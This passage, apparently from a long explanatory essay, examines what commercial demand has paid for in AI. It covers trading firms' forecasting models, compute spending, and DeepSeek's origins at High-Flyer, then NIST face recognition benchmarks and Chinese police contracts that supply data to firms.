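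The newest criticism, *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also uses effective complexity, but to argue the opposite. A model with 1,000 predictors and a very heavy penalty on large weights has only about one effective parameter, the average past return, while a model with 15 predictors and no penalty has 16. In Guo and colleagues' tests on the US market, a model without a penalty improved as it grew beyond the number of observations, but it was only recovering from its own overfitting and never beat the historical average. They also explain why the original model succeeded. It had no separate term for the average return, but its features did not average zero, so its forecasts partly tracked the historical average. When Guo and colleagues centred the features on zero, the forecasting power vanished.

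Large models look better at choosing among individual stocks. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, 2026) fitted up to 432 million candidate factors, each a portfolio based on some combination of company characteristics, to 180 months of returns. One method spread its weights over all the factors, while another used at most 180. The selective method did worse at smaller scales but slightly better at the largest, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.59 against 3.53. So searching a huge number of factors can help even if the final model uses few of them.

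The critics have the better evidence on timing the whole market. Forecasters have too little data, and spending more can't produce another century of monthly returns. Nagel thinks finance probably has far less data, relative to the complexity of its models, than many other uses of machine learning.

### Races worth half a tick

The best measurement of a relative payoff comes from high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. When a share's price jumps on one exchange, offers to sell at the old price can still be open on others. Firms race to buy the shares before the sellers cancel their offers, and the first to arrive makes a quick profit. Ordinary market data show only who won, because an order that arrives too late does not appear in the list of open offers.

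Aquilina and colleagues obtained about 2.2 billion messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other on 43 trading days in 2015, covering 350 large British companies. The messages include notices telling firms that they were too late, which help show when firms raced for the same trade. A typical share among the hundred largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and races made up 22 percent of trading volume. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth a little over half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can move), or about £2, and around a fifth of races lost money when measured one second later.

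These small sums add up to about £60 million a year in the UK and an estimated $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global estimate is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other reasonable definitions of a race. It excludes bonds, currencies, futures and options. Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

These races reward speed and don't themselves measure AI. All the competitors can see the same price change and know how to respond, whereas a better forecast can find a profit that nobody else had noticed. Firms in these races spend money on microwave links, undersea cables, specialised hardware, sites next to exchanges and skilled staff. The study is a good measure of how much a tiny lead can earn when the winner takes the whole prize. The prize doesn't depend on absolute speed. Even if every firm had identical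 equipment, the exchange would process one message before the others, and its sender would win the prize.

### Fraud and credit

Banks also pay for predictions about their customers, mostly to cut costs. A fraud model estimates the probability p that a card payment is fraudulent. Let L be the cost of allowing a fraud and c the cost of refusing a genuine payment, in lost fees and annoyed customers. The bank should refuse a payment when the expected cost of allowing it, p·L, is greater than the expected cost of refusing it, (1 − p)·c, which happens when p > c/(c + L). If a fraud costs $200 and a wrongful refusal costs $10, the bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 5 percent chance of fraud.

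Suppose 300,000 frauds a year still get past the bank's model, at a cost of $60 million. A better model that catches 10,000 more of them, without refusing more genuine payments, saves $2 million a year. The bank saves that money even if every other bank installs the same model on the same day, whereas a trading firm would gain almost nothing from a better model if all its competitors installed it at the same time.

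The contrast isn't perfect. Criminals who find one bank well defended may move to another, so a bank also benefits from having better defences than other banks. Criminals also change their methods, so a bank has to keep paying for new models just to hold its losses steady.

In credit scoring, the value of a better prediction depends more on how it compares with rivals' predictions. If a lender loses $300 million a year to unpaid loans, a score that avoids 2% of those losses without turning away good borrowers saves $6 million. The lender can also use the score to offer lower rates to people whom rivals wrongly consider risky. Those rivals then lose some of their best customers and keep the applicants who are riskier than they look, which gives them a reason to buy a better score too.

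### Private profit and social value

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained how information can be worth far more to the person who has it than to society. He distinguished foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will soon learn anyway, from discovery, which is finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose a trader hears an hour before anyone else that frost has ruined a coffee harvest. The trader can buy coffee at the old price from people who haven't heard. The trader's profit is their loss, and there is no more coffee than before. If several traders spend money trying to hear first, society is poorer by what they spend.

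High-frequency races fit this description closely, and Aquilina and colleagues call the competition for speed socially wasteful. Traders who post offers for others to accept bear the cost first. They charge more to protect themselves, so other investors pay too. By the study's estimate, trading would cost investors 17 percent less if exchanges removed the races, for instance by processing orders in frequent batches.

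Defenders of trading on forecasts reply that early information can change what people do. If the trader learns of the frost a month ahead, the price of coffee rises a month ahead, and roasters start using their stocks more slowly before the shortage. Hirshleifer himself accepted that foreknowledge has social value when it improves decisions about production. More accurate share prices can also help direct money to companies that will use it well. Firms with good forecasts can afford to offer other traders better prices, because they are less likely to be surprised by a sudden price move, and this makes trading cheaper for everyone.

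Some evidence supports the claim about cheaper trading. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human dealers to electronic markets was clearly an improvement overall. But most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. The reply is therefore much stronger for forecasts weeks or months ahead than for the last few microseconds of speed, since no company can change its plans in that time. A trading firm has little reason to consider this difference when deciding which to pay for, because a dollar of profit from either is worth the same to it.

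## What have trading profits paid for?

Trading firms spend some of the money they earn from their forecasts on chips and data centres. Jane Street, which has about 3,500 employees, had a record $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, before pay and other costs. Its trading revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $16.1 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to 杨, in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In April 2026 the firm committed about $6 billion to renting AI compute from CoreWeave, a cloud company. CoreWeave (2026) announced that Jane Street had also bought $1 billion of its shares, at $109 each.

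In September, Jane Street reportedly signed a larger contract, agreeing to pay Crusoe, a data centre company, about $13 billion over five years for clusters of AI chips. Bloomberg got the figure from unnamed sources, and neither firm had confirmed it when The Next Web published *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe*. Spread evenly, the contract costs $2.6 billion a year, or less than 7 percent of Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue. If the CoreWeave contract also ran for five years, the two together would cost just under 10 percent of that revenue each year.

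It is unclear how much of the revenue came from better forecasts, because busy markets raise income for every trading firm. A Bloomberg headline attributed a 50 percent rise in earnings at XTX Markets, a London firm, to a global surge in trading. Jane Street seems convinced that more compute would help. Ron Minsky, who co-heads its technology group, said in May 2026 that a shortage of compute was holding back many of its experiments and new ideas. The firm then had tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training) and expected to have hundreds of thousands before long. It was also in early talks about building data centres that would add 100 to 200 megawatts of capacity.

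### What the models do

Most of this compute trains models to predict prices. XTX Markets (2025) forecasts prices for more than 50,000 financial instruments, including shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, and uses these forecasts to trade over $250 billion a day. Jane Street says it trains large models on "massive volumes of noisy data". Some firms also train language models to extract usable signals from messy sources such as satellite images (McMurray, *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*).

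Large models are too slow for the fastest trades. Some of Jane Street's strategies have to respond within 100 nanoseconds. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* estimates that an advanced language model might take a million times as long, or a tenth of a second. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading finds that such models predict prices well one minute ahead but answer too slowly for the firm to profit from the predictions. Much of his job is looking for the best trade-off between accuracy and speed. Trading firms therefore have a reason to pay for faster models as well as more accurate ones.

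Short-term forecasts also come with far more data. Someone who forecasts the whole stock market each month may need about 1,000 months to tell a slight skill from luck. US exchanges are open for 390 minutes a day, so an equally good forecast of one share's next minute would get 1,000 tests in under three days. Forecasting thousands of shares produces results even faster, although shares often move together, so the tests aren't fully independent. This is probably why trading firms keep finding uses for larger models, while academics who work with monthly market returns struggle to show that size helps.

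### Mines, mountains and Finland

XTX has gone furthest in building its own facilities. In January 2025, it had more than 25,000 GPUs and about 250 employees, and said its needs had "outgrown available leasing options". It planned to spend over €1 billion on up to five data centres in Kajaani, northern Finland. The first, with 22.5 megawatts for computing, was running by November 2026. By then, XTX had invested more than €400 million and expected to open a second building in 2027 and a third in 2028, as the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026) reported.

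According to Butcher's *Data centre spending is coming for pay at hedge funds*, Hudson River Trading is spending $1 billion on AI, including a data centre in a mine inside a Norwegian mountain. The firm's trading revenue and net income in the third quarter of 2026 were flat from a year earlier, despite higher infrastructure spending. One quarter proves little, but this can happen when the return on compute depends on how much a firm has relative to its rivals, and they are buying more too.

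Optiver, another trading firm, has "billions in capital expenditure planned", and its chief executive calls this an investment cycle of ten years or more. He thinks renting is much more expensive than owning. At some hedge funds, clients pay part of the technology bill directly. Butcher reports that D. E. Shaw will add a technology surcharge of 0.12 percent at one of its funds, on top of a 3 percent management fee and 35 percent of the profits.

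### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

All of this spending was meant to improve trading. The clearest case of trading profits paying for general-purpose AI is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer.

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer in 2015 to trade Chinese shares with mathematical models. It took its first stock position generated by a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) on 21 October 2016. It later built two computing clusters, spending 200 million yuan (about $27 million) on Fire-Flyer I and, in 2021, 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) on Fire-Flyer II, according to Caproasia's *China AI Startup DeepSeek to Raise $7.4 Billion* (2026). High-Flyer also apologised to its investors in 2021 for record losses, which it blamed on badly timed trades.

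In 2021, before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China, Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia GPUs for an AI side project rather than for trading. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) repeats a business partner's memory of Liang talking about building a cluster of 10,000 chips to train his own models. The partner didn't take him seriously and thought only giants such as ByteDance could do it.

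In 2023 Liang founded DeepSeek to develop AGI. High-Flyer incubated the laboratory, and Liang has said the research money came from the fund's research and development budget. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 with a model called R1, partly because the model reportedly cost less than $6 million to develop. Some rivals doubt that figure. Even if it is right, it cannot include the cost of the hardware, since Fire-Flyer II alone cost more than twenty times as much. R1 also depended on years of earlier spending by High-Flyer.

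High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6 percent on average in 2025, and the firm managed more than 70 billion yuan, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). An investment director at another firm estimated that this could have brought in over $700 million in revenue, assuming a 1 percent management fee and 20 percent of the gains. Not all of the return came from forecasting skill. High-Flyer's main funds hold shares and try to beat an index, so they rise with the market, and similar Chinese funds averaged 35 percent that year.

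By 2026 DeepSeek needed more than this. It planned to add about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). That is more than forty times the capacity of XTX's first Finnish data centre. In June DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, in a round that raised over $7 billion, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026).

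The terms kept Liang in charge. He put in 20 billion of the more than 50 billion yuan raised. The internet company Tencent invested 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *DeepSeek首次融资落地* that outside investors had to put their money into partnerships that Liang manages. They got no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years. The only exception was a state AI fund, which invested 1 billion yuan directly, with voting rights and no lock-up.

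DeepSeek's second funding round closed in October at $15 billion, about twice the original target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Shortly before, *DeepSeek 站在了 IPO 门前* (旧叔, 2026) had put the valuation at about 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) and described much the same terms, with no votes or board seats for outside investors and a five-year lock-up. Liang still controlled about 84 percent of the shares. DeepSeek may list in Shanghai early in 2027.

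Together the two rounds raised about $22 billion, more than thirty times High-Flyer's estimated revenue for 2025. DeepSeek's sales were running at about $1 billion a year by late September, so the laboratory was probably bringing in more revenue than the hedge fund that created it.

### Commercial demand or one owner's choice?

High-Flyer used deep learning to trade, so demand for better trading models gave it a reason to build clusters and hire people who could run them. Trading profits paid for both. Without that business, Liang would have had much less money to spend on chips before the export restrictions.

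Liang set out to build AGI and released DeepSeek's models for anyone to use. A fund that only wanted better trades would have kept its researchers working on price forecasts and kept the results to itself, so the wish for better forecasts doesn't explain why he founded DeepSeek. In a 2024 interview he said that "our goal isn't quick profits", and in May 2026 he was still telling prospective investors that he was committed to AGI, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Jane Street has the same commercial reason to improve its forecasts, and its 2025 trading revenue was more than fifty times High-Flyer's estimated revenue, but it has spent its compute budget on trading.

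DeepSeek can be seen as a good investment, but its value comes from a different market than trading. At a valuation of 500 billion yuan, Liang's 84 percent is worth roughly $60 billion, far more than High-Flyer's fees could have earned him. The people who pay for DeepSeek's models and shares want general-purpose AI. Trading supplied the chips, the experience and the first money, but Liang decided what to do with them, so nobody could have predicted DeepSeek from the size of the market for trading models.

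Other trading firms have invested in AI companies without running them. XTX has a stake in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Jane Street led a $700 million investment in the chip designer Etched that valued it at $21 billion. These investments pass trading profits on to AI developers and their suppliers, but any rich investor could have made them, and they don't depend on anything the firms learned from forecasting prices.

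### What leaves the firms

Trading firms keep their forecasting methods secret to stay ahead of rivals, and they are often vague even about their hardware. McMurray collected descriptions from the websites and job adverts of nine firms, and four firms didn't give even a rough number of GPUs. Hudson River Trading said only that its GPU fleet was "larger than most national labs".

Trading firms can be more open about tools such as storage software, which don't reveal what the firms trade and would help a rival much less than a better forecast would. XTX, for example, has used its technical blog to describe TernFS, a file system for spreading enormous amounts of data across several sites.

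XTX also pays for research it doesn't need to keep secret. It funds the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a competition for AI systems that solve olympiad-style problems. The competition's third progress prize was worth $2.2 million. XTX and the charity Renaissance Philanthropy launched a $9 million fund for AI in mathematics and later announced another $13.5 million. XTX also gave €3 million to Project Numina, pledged £26 million for pure mathematics at British universities and committed $40 million to a fund for talented young mathematicians and scientists.

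These commitments total roughly $100 million, about a tenth of the planned budget for the Finnish site. Most of the money supports mathematics and mathematicians, and perhaps $30 million is for AI. These sums are large for academic mathematics but very small compared with the cost of training leading AI models. They are also philanthropy, which XTX could stop without affecting its trading.

Other firms support research that is closer to their business. Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. G-Research has funded 36 researchers through a European network of AI laboratories and supports 43 doctoral students at eight British universities. Capital Fund Management, in Paris, has set up a machine learning laboratory where staff can do academic research without having to produce trading signals straight away. These examples come from Hedgeweek's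 *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* (2026), which also reports that Hudson River Trading, XTX and Optiver have dedicated AI research groups.

Trading firms support academic work largely because they have to compete with AI developers for staff. AI developers can offer researchers public recognition, which a secretive trading firm finds hard to match, and a laboratory that does academic work helps. Capital Fund Management also hopes to spot advances that could later improve its trading. Such work is probably the main way trading firms add to public knowledge of AI.

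### Competition for chips and people

Recruiters estimate that a new machine learning PhD can earn $450,000 to $650,000 in the first year at a quantitative trading firm, and sometimes $800,000. Trading firms and AI labs also hire from each other. Several Hudson River Trading employees have gone to OpenAI, and researchers from the hedge fund Two Sigma have joined Anthropic. Former Google DeepMind scientists have moved to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities.

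Researchers who move to a trading firm mostly stop contributing to public AI research, so each move is a loss to general AI. The overall loss depends on how many researchers move each way, and Hedgeweek gives only examples, not totals. If higher pay attracts few new people, as Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found for inventors, then much of the money only moves a limited group of researchers between employers. The scholarships could ease the shortage, but a doctorate takes years.

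The evidence suggests that AI developers are making it harder for financial firms to get chips. An infrastructure engineer told Butcher that financial firms bidding for GPUs and cloud space against "the likes of Anthropic" are "being crowded out". Bobby Jain, the founder of the hedge fund Jain Global, made a similar complaint and expects the biggest providers to favour their biggest clients. Access to compute was a major reason he decided to return his investors' money and manage money only for Millennium, a much larger fund. Some trading firms have looked for second-hand GPUs.

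These accounts come from people with an interest in the matter, one of whom is anonymous. They are consistent with what the firms are doing, since a company that could easily rent enough chips would have less reason to put a data centre inside a mountain. Citadel Securities has dealt with the GPU shortage another way, by using Google's own AI chips much more, which it considers four times as powerful and 30 percent cheaper.

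Trading firms must also leave AI developers with fewer chips, because a GPU that is forecasting share prices cannot train a chatbot at the same time. The effect is probably small, since even Jane Street's contracts are minor compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are investing in AI. Long contracts can also increase the supply of compute by helping data centre companies borrow to expand. Crusoe, for example, sought a loan to buy chips, using its Jane Street contracts as security. But when chip factories are already working at full capacity, such loans mostly affect who gets the next chips.

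## What has demand for face recognition produced?

Developers of face recognition have submitted their methods to public tests since 2000, while trading firms keep their forecasting methods secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the tests on photographs that it withholds from the developers, so its results give an independent measure of how fast the technology has improved.

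A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face, and compares two templates to score how alike the photographs are. Two photographs count as showing the same person if their score reaches the buyer's threshold.

One-to-one matching compares two pictures, such as a traveller's live picture and passport photograph. It can fail to match two pictures of the same person or wrongly match pictures of different people. One-to-many matching searches a whole database for one face, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains how to measure its errors. Testers find the miss rate by searching for people who are in the database and counting how often the system fails to return the right person with a score at or above the threshold. They find the false positive rate by searching for people who are not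 in the database and counting how often the system returns anyone.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. A miss rate therefore means little on its own, because anyone can cut it by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives.

Searching is much harder than checking one pair. If m is the chance that two different people score above the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search of N strangers produces at least one false positive is

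1 − (1 − m)^N

NIST often reports one-to-one results at a false match rate of one in a million. At that rate, almost every search of a database of 12 million people would produce a false positive. Limiting false positives to one search in a thousand requires a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. The similarity threshold must then be so high that many genuine matches also fall below it.

Customers need very different thresholds. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) gives three examples. Police investigating a crime may need no threshold, because an officer can look through the fifty most similar faces. A driving licence office may receive tens of thousands of photographs a day and want to catch people who apply under a second name, but it only has enough staff to review the strongest matches. A cruise ship that lets passengers board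 by face alone has to keep strangers off.

### What fewer errors are worth

Suppose a country runs 100 million automatic border checks a year. Each time a gate fails to match a genuine traveller, an officer spends $2 worth of time checking the passport by hand. Cutting the failure rate from 4 percent to 2 percent prevents 2 million failures and saves $4 million a year. Cutting it from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent also halves the failures, but it prevents only 100,000 of them and saves $0.2 million, a twentieth as much. Eliminating the remaining failures would save only another $0.2 million.

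The agency can also use a better algorithm to improve security. It can raise the threshold so that fewer impostors get through, without delaying more travellers. An impostor may cost the country far more than $2, and so may a missed match when somebody applies for a visa under a false name. False positives can also be expensive. NIST gives the example of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which US regulators banned from using face recognition for five years after its system produced thousands of false positives.

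Face recognition is now mainstream in access control, payments, digital identity, border control and policing, according to *Prove-it time for face biometrics providers as tech hits cross-sector mainstream* (Burt, 2026). As with the misread documents, an improvement made late in a system's development is worth more when the system has more users.

But customers who keep an old algorithm don't pay for a new one. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, warned in June 2026 that some organisations risk running outdated algorithms, and urged them to write contracts that let them update. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) compares old and new algorithms using two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the pictures, while two from 2024 and 2025 gave scores so high that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach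 them.

### Competing for first place

Contracts might make developers compete over hundredths of a percentage point, even though savings of $0.2 million would not. Suppose two developers bid for a border contract worth $5 million a year. Their failure rates are 0.11 percent and 0.10 percent, and their bids are otherwise identical. The better system saves the agency only $20,000 a year, but if the agency always picks the most accurate one, that lead is worth $5 million a year to the developer. The agency's payoff is still the cost savings, but each developer's payoff depends on how its accuracy compares with its rival's. The loser therefore has an equally strong reason to improve before the contract comes up for renewal.

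NIST's tests make such small leads visible. They are free and open to developers anywhere, and a developer can enter a new algorithm every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that developers had entered more than 350 algorithms in the one-to-one test by March 2026. In 2017 the US intelligence research agency IARPA paid cash prizes to the developers of the most accurate algorithms in a separate NIST competition.

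Companies advertise their positions in the NIST rankings. ROC (2025), a Denver developer, called itself the number one American vendor and, in searches, the number two "Western" provider. Both labels leave out Chinese competitors. The trade publication Biometric Update reported even a move from 289th place to 178th, in *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. Developers evidently think buyers look at the rankings. It is much less clear how many contracts depend on them, and Grother stresses that the tests are not certification or procurement.

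Rankings also influence which errors are worth removing. NIST's online table for one-to-one matching covers seven sets of photographs, but by default it sorts developers by their results on only one, which compares visa pictures with border pictures. At a NIST conference, Brendan Klare of ROC complained that most people treat this default order as the overall ranking, although a developer with the second-lowest average error across all seven sets appeared fifth (Klare, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*). He also pointed out that no ongoing test covered matching selfies to identity cards, which banks do on a massive scale. Developers therefore have no public ranking to show how well they do it.

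### A method from outside the industry

Commercial demand was already substantial in the early 2010s. In *Facial recognition up to 30% more accurate now than in 2010*, Grother told Biometric Update that one-to-many searching was the largest market for the technology, and that customers used it to find duplicate records and fraudulent applications for passports and driving licences. But accuracy improved slowly. Between 2010 and 2013 the Japanese company NEC, which had the most accurate algorithm, cut its misses by about 30 percent, while the other active developers cut theirs by around 10 percent.

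Over the next five years the error rates collapsed. In 2018 Grother and colleagues repeated their 2013 test exactly, searching police mugshots in a database of 1.6 million people:

| Miss rate of the best algorithm | October 2013 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not in first place | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person below a threshold that allows a false positive in one search in a thousand | 9.7% | 1.6% |

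NEC had earlier reduced its misses by about 11 percent a year. From 2013 to 2018, the rate at which the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first fell by about 46 percent a year. At NEC's earlier pace, that rate would have been about 2.4 percent in 2018, ten times the actual rate. By then, Microsoft and Yitu, a Chinese start-up, had overtaken NEC, and at least 28 developers had algorithms more accurate than the best of 2013.

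Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to convolutional neural networks. These networks pass small filters over an image in many layers, so that later layers can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Developers train a network on many photographs of the same people, adjusting the filters until pictures of one person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Through this training, the network can learn to ignore changes in lighting, expression and head angle, which made many older algorithms fail.

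The biometrics industry adopted this method but did not invent it. *Facial Recognition Performance Measurement* (Grother, 2020) lists what made better face recognition possible, including tools for scraping pictures from websites, the spread of the web, convolutional networks from around 1998 and much deeper ones from around 2012. It also lists NIST's tests, but the other items had little to do with people buying biometric systems. In 2018 Grother and colleagues thought further gains might come from network designs such as Resnets and Inception, which researchers had developed for general object recognition.

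Commercial money paid for some of the early work on face recognition. DeepFace, an influential network from 2014, came from Facebook, which had billions of photographs and wanted to suggest whom to tag in them. But much of this research aimed to handle the varied poses and lighting of news and social media pictures, and the standard academic test was easy because it compared pairs of faces with a loose threshold. Passport offices and police forces had to search databases of up to 100 million people, often with very few pictures of each person, and could tolerate hardly any false positives. The face recognition industry contributed by adapting the networks to this harder task.

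Demand for biometrics paid for gradual improvement in face recognition before deep convolutional networks arrived, and it then gave dozens of companies a reason to adopt them quickly. More demand in 2010 might have paid for larger collections of training photographs, but it seems unlikely to have produced deep convolutional networks much sooner. Studies of drug development suggest a similar limit, since larger markets brought more new products without clearly speeding up the science behind them.

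### Progress since 2018

Algorithms still missed many matches at strict thresholds. In 2018, Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45 percent of searches of a database of 12 million people. With a threshold that allowed one false positive per thousand searches, it missed the right person in 15.8 percent. A different algorithm had the lowest miss rate at that setting, 10.7 percent. A police force with officers to review the results would therefore have picked a different supplier from a licence office with no reviewers.

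Those errors have since become rare too. By July 2024 SenseTime's miss rate was 0.10 percent and NEC's was 0.15 percent at the same false positive rate, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*. In 2023 the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88 percent of searches in the test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In one-to-one matching, Idemia's failure rate fell from 13 percent to 0.6 percent between 2017 and 2020, with false matches at one in a million.

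Comparisons with 2018 are rough because the photographs and databases differ between tests. NIST (2021) also removed some unsuitable pictures, such as those of T-shirts and tattoos of faces, which lowered every algorithm's miss rate. Removing them probably explains only a small part of a fall from more than 10 percent to a few tenths of a percent or less.

More recently, progress has depended on how difficult the photographs are. Klare compared the ten best one-to-one algorithms from the three years up to April 2025 with the ten best older ones. Accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed. Errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.3 at border kiosks, 1.5 when comparing visa pictures with border pictures, and more than 3 when the head was turned by over 45 degrees. If the two groups are about three years apart, a factor of 1.5 means roughly 13 percent fewer errors a year, close to NEC's pace before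 neural networks.

Research would move away from mugshots in this way if its payoff came from saving costs, because few errors remained to remove. But mugshot tests may also be reaching a limit that more research can't overcome. Klare asked whether the remaining failures were identical twins, unusable pictures or mistakes in NIST's identity labels. If all the best algorithms give the same "wrong" answer, the label may be wrong. He also noted that searches of large mugshot databases were still improving, so one-to-one tests with a stricter threshold might reveal differences between algorithms that the current tests miss.

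In a June 2026 talk, Grother asked whether face recognition was a solved problem. He had put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched for it using other pictures from his life. Ten recent algorithms found him in photographs taken up to 17 years later, in shadow and in full profile. They struggled with only a few pictures. With one, he didn't appear among the first fifty candidates, and with another, only a single Chinese algorithm found him, in 15th place. According to Grother, a leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the database if the stored picture isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is good enough. Very poor pictures, long-term ageing, injuries and children's faces still cause errors, and twins remain a separate problem.

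Sellers describe a contest that is still active. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in every kind of mugshot search, and that its errors in comparing visa and border pictures had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. This is the vendor's own statement, and the drop in errors describes its own progress rather than the best result in the field. A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the search rankings, according to Singal (2026) in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*.

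*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps between developers are narrowing and that they increasingly compete on recognizing faces from the side, performance in real use and handling very large databases. ROC advertises that it can search 12 million records in 1.45 seconds. In 2018, some algorithms missed the match in a few tenths of a percent of searches while others missed it in more than half, and Grother and colleagues saw no sign of the technology becoming a commodity. By 2025, Klare was telling government agencies that dozens of suppliers offered top-level accuracy, so they could choose on cost, customer support and hardware.

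If buyers follow that advice, a lead of a hundredth of a percentage point no longer wins the $5 million contract. The developer's reward for better accuracy then falls back towards the small savings in the border example, which is a reason to spend research money elsewhere.

### Police cameras and shop software

Government customers can give developers data as well as money. Chinese police agencies have vast amounts of surveillance video, and a company that builds face recognition for them often gets access to it. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether this access helps the company make products for other customers.

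They identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and matched them to nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system in 2018 that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. They could not see how much data each firm received, so they counted the high-resolution cameras that local governments had already bought. They classed a police contract as data-rich if the agency's area had more cameras per person than the median, and as data-scarce if it had fewer.

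The study measured output using the new software and major upgrades that Chinese firms must register with a government ministry. A neural network sorted the products by customer. For example, it classified "Visual recognition system for smart retail" as commercial and a system for monitoring main roads as governmental.

The study uses a design called triple differences. It compares each firm's output before and after its first police contract, compares that change with the output of firms at other stages, and then compares firms with data-rich contracts to firms with data-scarce ones. In simplified form, a firm's total number of commercial products k half-years after the contract is

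usual level for the firm + general trend + b(k) + d(k) · Data

Data is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-scarce one. The term b(k) is the change that follows any police contract, including the effects of money, reputation and experience. The quantity of interest is d(k), the extra change that comes with a data-rich contract.

After three years, firms with data-scarce contracts had gained about 5.8 commercial products relative to the general trend (b). Firms with data-rich contracts had gained about 1.9 more (d), for a total of nearly eight. The 1.9-product difference equals about 20 percent of what firms had produced before their contracts. Given its standard error, its plausible range is roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 additional government products.

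It is surprising that both increased, because a police contract could easily have crowded out commercial work. Engineers who are building a police system can't build shop software at the same time. But a firm can reuse the video it gets through police work, or an algorithm trained on it, in its commercial products. A program that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next needs many of the same abilities as one that follows a shopper around a store.

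Beraja and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Stronger firms might win the data-rich contracts. These firms were older and had more capital, but their output had not been growing faster beforehand, and allowing for their age, funding and earlier software left the result almost unchanged.
- Data-rich contracts might be larger, come from richer areas or involve different work. Controlling for the value of the contract, local income and the wording of the task made little difference.
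- A prestigious contract might attract investors and customers. The effect was still there among subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary, when a further contract should reveal little about quality.
- Political connections might help a firm both win contracts and sell software. The effect survived when the study left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when it left out contracts in a firm's home province.

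Firms registered more software for storing and moving data after winning data-rich contracts, so they may also have learned to handle large datasets. But controlling for how much of this software they had made before barely changed the main estimate. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the data and the trained algorithms were themselves valuable.

The checks are strong evidence that access to data led to more products. The result held for major releases alone and for software that analyses video, which is technically demanding, so trivial updates don't explain it. Firms with more products also had higher market values. But neither product counts nor market values measure capability, since two new programs could run on the same algorithm and recognise faces no more accurately than the old ones. The network that sorted the products typically identified the intended customer correctly only 72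 percent of the time, although the results held when the study used only the network's most confident classifications.

The estimate also doesn't show how much the police's money achieved, because both groups of firms had paying police customers and the comparison is designed to remove most of what they had in common. It covers only firms that won contracts. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that giving data to selected companies could discourage others from entering the market, in which case the sector would gain less than the winners did.

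### Unrest and procurement

Police demand for face recognition in China depends partly on politics. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest led governments to buy more face recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. They studied 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. The firms with contracts then developed more software for government and commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues interpret this as a possible loop in which the state buys the technology to stay in power, its contracts help the technology develop, and better technology is more useful for staying in power.

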